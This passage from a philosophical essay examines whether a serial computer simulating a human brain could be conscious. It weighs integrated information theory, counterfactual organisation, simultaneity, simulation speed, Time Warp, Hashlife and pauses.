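Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2019) replied that the science of consciousness should go beyond functionalism and behaviourism. If behaviour doesn't settle what a system experiences, two systems can behave alike and still differ in experience, and a theory that allows for this isn't unscientific for doing so. Negro (2020) drew a related distinction between third-person approaches, which start from what an observer can measure, and approaches that start from experience. The unfolding argument assumes a third-person approach, but IIT starts from what each of us supposedly knows about our own experience.

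This position is consistent, but it relies heavily on IIT's supposedly self-evident starting points. Although it is hard to doubt that my experience exists, I can't observe whether anything else in my head has an experience at another speed.

Another defence is to test a theory on healthy adults and then extend it to other systems. Tononi and Koch compare this to black holes, which physicists inferred from a theory of gravity before anyone had confirmed they existed. Scientists often reason this way and are right to. But different theories can fit the same human data and imply opposite conclusions about other systems. The physical and computational versions of premise 1 do this, because brains have both kinds of feedback.

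The problem also affects theories that aren't about causal structure. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) analyses tests that compare the experience a theory predicts from a system's inner workings with the experience scientists infer from its reports. If the prediction and the inference can vary independently, one can always find a system with different workings and the same reports, so any informative theory is already false. If the reports completely determine the prediction, no test can count against the theory. A functionalist who equates consciousness with the right behaviour therefore avoids the unfolding argument, but ends up with a theory that can't be refuted.

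So the unfolding argument doesn't show that feedback is irrelevant, but it does show that behavioural evidence alone can't establish premise 1 in the physical sense. It also gives someone who denies that a serial Simone is conscious no test that could convince her.

### Comparing responses to every intervention

Kanai and Ma define counterfactual behaviour to include how a system's parts respond to interventions, so the definition covers more than outward behaviour but less than hardware. They argue that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, any system with the same organisation has the same experience, whatever its material. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from the assumption, so their contribution is mainly to specify what "the same organisation" means.

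They test the idea on three machines that give the same outputs as the two-unit circuit:

| Machine | Is there one part that does what y does at every tick? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent registers | Yes, the register for y | Passes |
| Unfolded network | No, a different unit takes over at each tick | Fails |
| Lookup table of outputs | No, nothing in the table does y's job | Fails |

To hold y at 0 for the whole run in the machine with persistent registers, an engineer fixes one register at 0, and all the later states change accordingly. In the unfolded network, the engineer has to fix y₀, y₁, y₂ and every later copy separately. Kanai and Ma conclude that the unfolded network lacks the circuit's organisation, even though it matches every output. They leave open whether experience requires a part that persists as the register does.

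A sceptic might say that this only counts the same interventions differently, since each change to y at a particular tick still has a counterpart in the unfolded network. Kanai and Ma can answer that a loop consists of one part influencing itself through others, and that the unfolded network has no such part. That seems right about loops, but it doesn't explain why experience should need them. Since the two networks give the same reports, Kanai and Ma are no better able than Tononi and Koch to show from behaviour that experience needs loops.

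The result of their test is less obvious for the two-table program, because the current value of y alternates between two memory locations, and holding y at 0 would mean holding both. A programmer could avoid this by copying each new value back to its old location at the end of the round. It would be odd if that small change determined whether Simone was conscious. Treating the two locations as a single part avoids the oddity, but if any set of locations can be a single part, so can y₀, y₁ and y₂ in the unfolded network. The program differs from the network in that it reuses its two locations for as long as it runs, but treating the two cases differently on that basis needs a principled justification.

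Kanai and Ma write that an ordinary stored-program computer may or may not pass, depending on how its hardware and program are organised. They call this a substantive scientific and philosophical question.

Whether the simulated loop is a causal loop in the computer depends on which interventions are relevant. The paper's definition requires the interventions on the brain and on the computer to match one to one. An engineer could damage the computer's working register so that it always held 0, which would disrupt every simulated neuron at once. No single change to a synapse in Simone's brain would do that. The computer therefore meets the definition if only changes to the stored values of neurons are relevant, but not if damage to the processor is relevant too.

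Excluding the processor may be justified. Cutting off a brain's blood supply, like stopping the processor, disrupts every neuron at once, yet hardly anyone counts the heart as part of the mind's organisation. But unlike blood, the processor carries every message between neurons. Kanai and Ma insist that a system's own organisation, not the person modelling it, must determine which interventions are relevant, but they haven't yet given a method for working this out for a real computer.

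### Whether the organisation can change material

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that a brain's organisation can be reproduced so easily in another material. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), he notes that living cells depend on processes at the scale of molecules, where constant random motion affects what a part can do and how it does it. He thinks a machine made of something else might match the broad outline of what cells do, but probably not the fine detail. He has also argued that brains have large-scale rhythms and electrical patterns as well as signals from cell to cell. A computer that simulates those rhythms represents them but doesn't have them.

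None of this relies on phi. Godfrey-Smith can agree that function matters to consciousness and still deny that a computer has the right functions, because when a living brain's functions are described in enough detail, very little else performs them.

This, like Maudlin's dangling piece of metal, weakens the argument from replacing neurons with chips one at a time. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* uses versions of that argument against Tononi and Koch's claim about simulated brains. If each chip does exactly what its neuron did, the person keeps reporting the same experiences, and it is awkward to say that their consciousness faded without their noticing. Godfrey-Smith would reply that a real neuron also responds to chemicals, fields and the state of its neighbours, so a chip that did exactly what the neuron did might have to be much like a neuron.

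The replacement argument also doesn't reach a serial machine. It ends with a separate chip for each neuron, connected as the neurons were. Someone would then have to merge the chips, one pair at a time, into a single processor with a memory. The outputs need never change, but the direct connections disappear, and according to IIT, consciousness depends on those connections.

Kanai and Ma would ask, much as Klatzmann and Doerig do, which fine details matter and what they do. If Godfrey-Smith can specify their role, Kanai and Ma will add it to the organisation that a simulation must share with the brain. Nobody has specified such a role for any particular molecular process, but doubt about whether these processes matter is enough for Godfrey-Smith to deny that a simulated brain must be conscious.

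### Whose parts count

The disagreement is about whether the units that matter are the program's variables or the hardware's parts. One argument for the hardware is that the wires and transistors are there whatever program runs, while the dependence between x and y disappears when someone loads a word processor instead. But the program is also physical, since its instructions are voltages in memory, and rewriting them alters the machine much as changing synapses alters a brain. Simone's neurons would also stop influencing one another as they do now if someone changed their synapses enough.

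Kanai and Ma add that treating transistors as the units is itself a choice made from outside the system. Some combination of hardware elements might reflect the system's own organisation better than the elements that engineers have named, and they suggest that one could even apply IIT to such combinations. Marshall and colleagues' rule about shared parts would be an obstacle, so a defender of simulated minds who wants to use IIT has to dispute that rule or find combinations that satisfy it.

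The other issue is whether more than one level can be conscious. If IIT's exclusion rule is wrong, the computer's tiny complexes could each have some minimal experience while the simulated Simone had hers. Kanai and Ma leave that possibility open and think the dispute with IIT about simulation depends on whether exclusion is true.

Tononi and Koch defend exclusion in two ways. They observe that a person has only one experience at a time, flowing at one speed. But if some other grain of my brain had its own experience, I would not expect to notice. They also object to counting a part's effects twice, once at the fine grain and again at the coarse one. That would be a mistake if it meant treating them as separate contributions, as if a river and its water molecules each wore away the bank in turn. But we ordinarily accept both descriptions of the erosion without adding them together, and it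 isn't clear why causes in a brain or a computer should be different.

Without exclusion, two people in conversation might form a third mind, and one brain might contain many overlapping minds. Kanai and Ma would then need another rule to determine which grains are conscious. They list several candidates but don't choose among them.

The framework of Chandaria and colleagues shows how much depends on this choice. It has levels for computation, causal structure, behaviour, the whole organism, and the organism in its surroundings. When they applied it to current language models, the credence that such a system is conscious ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending partly on which level they assumed to be critical. They warn that these figures illustrate the effect of assumptions and are not measurements.

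Research on brains could give the exclusion rule some support. If phi were highest for neurons measured over intervals of about 100 milliseconds, and experience changed at that pace, Tononi and Koch would have reason to think they had found the grain of the experiences people report. Experiences that nobody reports could still exist at other grains.

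## Order, simultaneity and speed

Besides order and speed, premise 3 could require simultaneity, because "the right time" can mean "at the same time". The two-unit circuit illustrates all three. Order means that (0,1) comes before (1,1), simultaneity means that units x and y change together at each tick, and speed depends on how long each tick lasts, perhaps a millisecond.

A clerk who uses the two-table method and takes an hour over each tick gets the order right. But the clerk never changes x and y at the same moment, and works 3.6 million times too slowly.

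### Running ahead and going back

A standard simulation finishes one simulated instant before it starts the next, so machine time and simulated time have the same order. On a parallel computer, the faster processors therefore have to wait for the slower ones to finish each instant.

In *Virtual Time* (1985), Jefferson proposed a method, Time Warp, that avoids the wait. Each part of the simulation runs ahead as if no message from another part will arrive late. If one does, the part goes back to a state from before the message was due and runs forward again. It also sends "antimessages" to cancel any messages it shouldn't have sent. Breitling, who studied the method formally, explains that it returns a correct result despite these mistakes.

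Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, used a limited version of this to simulate several areas of a marmoset's brain on up to 174 linked computers. Their program synchronizes all the neurons at regular intervals and lets them run ahead in between. It ran up to 1.4 times as fast as the simulator they had adapted.

Suppose a neuron fires at step 100 and its signal takes 5 steps to arrive. By the time the message gets through the computer network, the receiving neuron has reached step 108. The program returns that neuron to its state at step 104 and recalculates everything from step 105. If the receiving neuron fired at step 106 the first time but doesn't now, the program sends an "anti-spike", which subtracts the mistaken signal from the input of each neuron it was sent to.

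The only strict rule about order in Jefferson's method is that if event A causes event B, the computer must finish A before it starts B. If neither event influences the other, the computer can calculate them in either order, even if one happens later in simulated time. So the order of calculation could affect Simone's experience only if her experience depended on the order of events that don't influence one another. Premise 3 gives no reason to believe this, because feedback consists of influences.

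The discarded calculations are more puzzling. A simulator that can go back several seconds might calculate three seconds in which Simone hears nothing, then receive a late message that the doorbell rang, and calculate the same three seconds again with the bell. She will remember only the bell. But if running a simulation is enough for experience, and experience depends on what the machine is doing at the time, she presumably also had three seconds of silence that the program later removed from her history. Feng and colleagues' program is unlikely to raise this problem in practice, because with steps of a tenth of a millisecond, the mistake in the example would last less than a millisecond of simulated time.

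Large parallel computers have a reason to simulate some events out of order, because a processor that runs ahead doesn't have to wait for the others. A strictly serial machine never has to wait for another processor, so it has no need to run ahead and can easily keep simulated events in order.

### Skipping steps

Hashlife, which Bill Gosper devised in the early 1980s, skips some steps. It runs Conway's Game of Life, the grid of cells on which Muhlestein imagined running Woody's brain. An influence can spread by at most one cell per tick, so a block of 16 by 16 cells determines what the 8 by 8 block at its centre will be four ticks later. Hashlife works this out once and stores the answer. If the same block turns up again anywhere on the grid, the program looks up the answer instead of computing those four ticks again.

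Hashlife, an algorithm for simulating cellular automata, builds its results for large blocks of cells from those for smaller blocks. A block 1,024 cells wide allows a jump of 256 ticks, and with very regular patterns the program can cover more than four billion ticks. Brain activity repeats much less exactly, so the method would probably save little time on a realistic brain simulation.

With the input held at 1, the two-unit circuit returns exactly to its starting state every four ticks. A program that has stored this fact can jump ahead four million ticks by leaving x and y as they are. The result is correct, but x and y haven't affected each other during the jump.

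Hashlife isn't a recording, because it gives the right answer from any starting state and can't jump past a change in the input. But if experience depends on activity, as Maudlin claims, nobody has an experience during the skipped ticks. If Hashlife skipped a whole second of Woody's life, he would remember a second that he never experienced, or experienced only when the program first worked out the stored answer.

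If skipping steps, as Hashlife does, makes no difference to experience, then experience must depend only on which states follow from which. Those relations hold for the circuit whether or not a machine goes through the states, so it is hard to explain why anyone needs to run the simulation. A functionalist who finds this unacceptable can require the machine to calculate every step. A serial machine can do that, while even a parallel machine would fail to if it ran Hashlife.

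### One instant over many operations

A serial machine has to simulate events one after another, even when they happen at the same time in the brain. A processor that makes a billion updates a second needs 86 seconds to simulate a single instant in Simone's brain, because it has to update each of her 86 billion neurons once.

The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum think that this would remove something essential to consciousness. They do expect machines to be conscious, as the title of their paper *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024) makes clear. But the machine they have in mind, the Conscious Turing Machine, differs from an ordinary Turing machine in having about 16.8 million processors that work in parallel and a stage that holds one piece of information at a time.

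At every tick, each processor submits a piece of information to a competition. The pieces compete in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the winner reaches the stage after 24 rounds. The stage broadcasts it to the processors, which all receive it at the next tick. The Blums take as an axiom that this simultaneous reception evokes a "unitary experience". They think feelings such as pain also require the machine to model itself and the world, and its processors to unpack what they receive.

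Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*, argue that if a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program, simulated their model, it would lose the simultaneity completely. It would "record the existence of a simultaneous reception but not experience it". They add that the simulation would significantly alter other features on which the feeling of consciousness depends, including the model's architecture and its cycles of prediction and feedback.

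The Blums reach nearly the same conclusion as the LessWrong reply, even though they are confident that machines can be conscious. But they build simultaneity into their definition and their axiom, and they don't give an independent reason why a broadcast that reached the processors one after another would produce no experience.

It is also unclear how strict the requirement is. In the model, "simultaneous" means at the same tick, and the Blums give a tenth of a second as an example of a tick. A serial machine could copy one piece of information to 16.8 million places in that time if each copy took six nanoseconds, which is realistic for an ordinary computer. The rest of the work would be harder because each processor also takes 100 steps per tick, which adds up to nearly 17 billion steps a second across all the processors. But if a tick can last as long as necessary, the machine can finish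 everything within one tick. The Blums can then exclude a serial machine only by requiring the processors to receive the broadcast together in machine time.

Brains don't meet a strict requirement of simultaneity. A nerve signal travelling at 5 metres a second takes 20 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres, so a broadcast from one part of the brain reaches nearby areas well before distant ones. If a 20-millisecond delay is compatible with a unitary experience, anyone who thinks an 86-second delay isn't has to explain why.

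Exact simultaneity can't be necessary for consciousness. According to special relativity, two events have no absolute order if light couldn't travel from one to the other in the time between them. Light takes about half a nanosecond to cross a brain, so two neurons on opposite sides that fire closer together than that may be simultaneous for one observer and not for another. Jefferson credits the computer scientist Leslie Lamport with noticing that events in a network of computers are ordered in a very similar way. In Time Warp, the computer can calculate events from the same simulated instant in any order, and no part of the simulation can detect which order it used.

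The two-table method also keeps some simultaneity in machine time. The machine makes the changes at different times, but once table B is complete, the new values of all 86 billion neurons are in memory together, and they stay there while the machine works out the next instant. This might be enough if the unity of experience only required its contents to be present together. However, the Blums require the processors to receive something at the same time, which a serial machine can't provide.

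### When things happen and when they seem to

In *Time and the Observer* (1992), the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne give a good reason to think that an experience would not feel drawn out or broken up just because the computer calculates its parts over 86 seconds. They distinguish the time at which a brain represents an event from the time at which it represents that event as happening. The two can differ, just as a historian can write about 1918 before writing about 1914 without getting the dates wrong.

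In one experiment they cite, a red spot flashes briefly, followed by a green spot a short distance away. People report seeing one spot that moves and turns green about halfway across. The brain can't produce the change to green until it receives the green flash, but the change seems to happen before the spot reaches the green flash's location.

Perhaps people first experience two separate flashes and the brain then rewrites their memory, or perhaps the brain delays the experience until it has added the movement. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that over such short periods, there is no fact about which happened.

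The simulator that goes back several seconds raises the same question about Simone and the doorbell, except that an engineer could keep a complete log of what the computer did. The log would show that the computer calculated the silence first and the bell later, but not whether Simone experienced the silence. The difficulty is therefore not just a lack of detailed enough brain recordings.

If the computer updates two neurons 40 seconds apart but assigns both updates to the same simulated instant, their activity represents events as simultaneous. Simone will report that a simulated flash and bang happened together, because nothing in her brain records the 40-second gap.

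This doesn't refute the Blums, who ask what it takes to have an experience at all. But Dennett and Kinsbourne also deny that there is any single place or moment at which information becomes conscious. If they are right, it is a mistake to look for the moment when every processor receives the broadcast. The Blums agree with much of Dennett's functionalism, but their axiom about simultaneous reception is hard to reconcile with this claim.

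### A slow simulation in an ordinary world

Speed matters most obviously when a simulated person deals with the outside world. Lu and colleagues' Digital Brain took 65 seconds to simulate one second. At that rate, a question that took ten seconds to ask would last only 0.15 seconds for Simone. A musical note of 440 hertz would reach her simulated ears at 28,600 hertz, too high for a person to hear.

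Playing her the sounds 65 times more slowly would correct both problems. *Revati* (2026), a paper on testing computer systems, describes how engineers use a similar mismatch deliberately. If they run a program's clock ten times too slowly, a network connection that carries one gigabit a second carries ten gigabits in each second the program measures. If the computer also simulates Simone's surroundings, the mismatch disappears, because every clock she can see has slowed by the same amount as her brain.

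The same reasoning applies to the word "rapid" in premise 1. In a simulation that runs 65 times slower than the brain, the 50-millisecond delay at which a mask works best would take 3.25 seconds of machine time, but the mask would have the same effect because the activity it interrupts would be equally slowed. Masking experiments show that feedback has to be fast compared with other processes in the brain, and an accurate simulation preserves those relative speeds however slowly it runs.

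Many functionalists think consciousness needs no more speed than this, since the update function doesn't specify how long the calculation should take. On this view, Simplicio's clerk could produce Simone's experience with pencil and paper over billions of years. So could somebody who drew the ones and zeros in sand and erased the old table after each tick, as long as they followed the rules reliably and the marks stayed intact.

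Imagining Simone being slowed down gradually strengthens the case for this view. It would be surprising if she lost consciousness when the computer ran one percent slower, and no particular speed stands out as the point where she would. This isn't conclusive, because some physical effects depend on speed. A bicycle dynamo that turns too slowly won't light the lamp, although it goes through the same positions in the same order. But we know why a dynamo has to turn quickly, and a defender of premise 3 needs to give a similar explanation for consciousness.

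Salom (2020), in *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, takes the comparison with writing further. Salom argues in steps that a brain working entirely by classical physics can have no more power to produce experience than printing a certain sequence of digits, by any method and on any surface. Salom thinks the most plausible conclusion is that classical physics is not enough for consciousness, and looks to quantum mechanics instead. But at some step in the argument, printing digits that are already settled must replace calculating each state from the last. Anyone who thinks that recordings aren't conscious can reject the argument at that step and still accept that slow calculation is as good as fast.

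### Whether consciousness has its own speed

Milinkovic and Aru's view that brains compute in physical time could explain why speed would matter for consciousness. If ion flows and continuous fields are themselves the relevant computation, it may depend on their actual rates.

Speed could affect consciousness through the brain's electric fields. The voltage that a neuron produces in the fluid around it is proportional to its current, the amount of charge that moves per second. If every process in a living brain took a thousand times as long, the same ions would produce a thousandth of the voltage. On McFadden's field theory, a slower brain could therefore have a different experience or none. Simultaneity could matter too, since the fields of many neurons add up only if they are active together.

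IIT's claim about temporal grain concerns the interval over which phi is highest and does not set a minimum speed. Tononi and Koch suggest 100 milliseconds for human experience because they expect phi in a brain to be highest over that interval. If every process in a brain became a thousand times slower, its parts would do in 100 seconds exactly what they now do in 100 milliseconds, and phi would have the same value over the longer interval. IIT should therefore predict a slower experience, not the absence of one. Its objection to a serial Simone concerns the computer's hardware, so a faster computer would not remove it.

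The Blums' model has no fixed speed either. They give examples in which its clock ticks 10 or 100 times a second, and their definition of conscious attention is the same in both cases. A very slow version would still meet that definition as long as all its processors received each broadcast at the same time.

### Pauses and shared processors

A computer can also stop partway through a calculation. ImperialViolet points out that a computer could pause a simulated person for a few hundred milliseconds to do something else without affecting the computation. A year's pause wouldn't change Simone's later states either, and she would notice it only by finding that the world outside had suddenly moved on.

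If experience depends on activity, Simone isn't conscious during the pause. A pause in the middle of an experience is harder to judge. Suppose an experience takes 100 milliseconds of simulated time, or 1,000 steps, and the computer runs half of them this year and half next year. A functionalist can say the experience took a year, just as a game of chess by post can take a year even if the players spend only a few hours on it. Someone who thinks experience needs an unbroken physical process can say the pause prevented the experience. But then they have to decide how long a gap can be, and the serial simulation already leaves 86 seconds between updates to each neuron.

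ImperialViolet uses the pauses between states for a reductio. If the computer can do any other work during a pause, it could treat Simone's state as an enormous number and keep adding 1, restarting from zero when it runs out of digits. Eventually it would reach her next state, and later the one after that. In the meantime it would pass through every possible state of everyone whose brain could be described with the same number of digits, so all of them would live every possible life.

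The comparison fails because the counter never applies the circuit's rules. With the input at 1, the two-unit circuit goes through the states 00, 01, 11, 10 and 00. A two-bit binary counter that starts at 00 passes through the same states in the same order over eight additions, if we ignore the numbers in between. But if the input changes to 0 at 11, the circuit stays at 11, while the counter moves on to 00. A simulation would also stay at 11, even after a pause, because it applies the circuit's rules to the stored state and the new input. The reductio therefore works only against people who think it is enough for the right states to appear in the right order.

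The computer can also run two people at once, each at half speed. It could update one of Simone's neurons, then one of Woody's, then another of Simone's. The processor's working register would alternate between her numbers and his, but changing a value in his table would never change a value in hers. If minds depend on which stored values influence which, the machine is running two people. Someone who identifies a mind with a continuous stream of physical operations would find it harder to count two people, because the computer has only one stream.

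Interleaving also makes it awkward to claim that slowness reduces consciousness. Adding another 998 people would slow everyone to a thousandth of the processor's full speed. If the claim were right, Simone's consciousness would fade because the computer had more people to simulate, although she would go through the same states and give the same answers. This could be true, but neither she nor anyone who questioned her could find out.

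### Which requirements a serial machine meets

Some theories require only timing within the simulation, and others require the hardware itself to have the right timing:

| Requirement | Does a serial simulation meet it? | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| States occur in the right order | Yes, if it calculates every step | Functionalists who require the machine to go through the states |
| Processes have the right speeds relative to one another | Yes | Lamme's recurrent processing theory and the workspace theory |
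| Changes happen together in machine time | No, though their results are in memory together | The Blums, and perhaps field theories |
| Processes take the same number of seconds as in a brain | No, for a network the size of a brain | Field theories, and perhaps Milinkovic and Aru |

Premise 3 therefore excludes a serial machine only if consciousness requires simultaneity or speed in machine time, and the experiments on feedback don't support either requirement.
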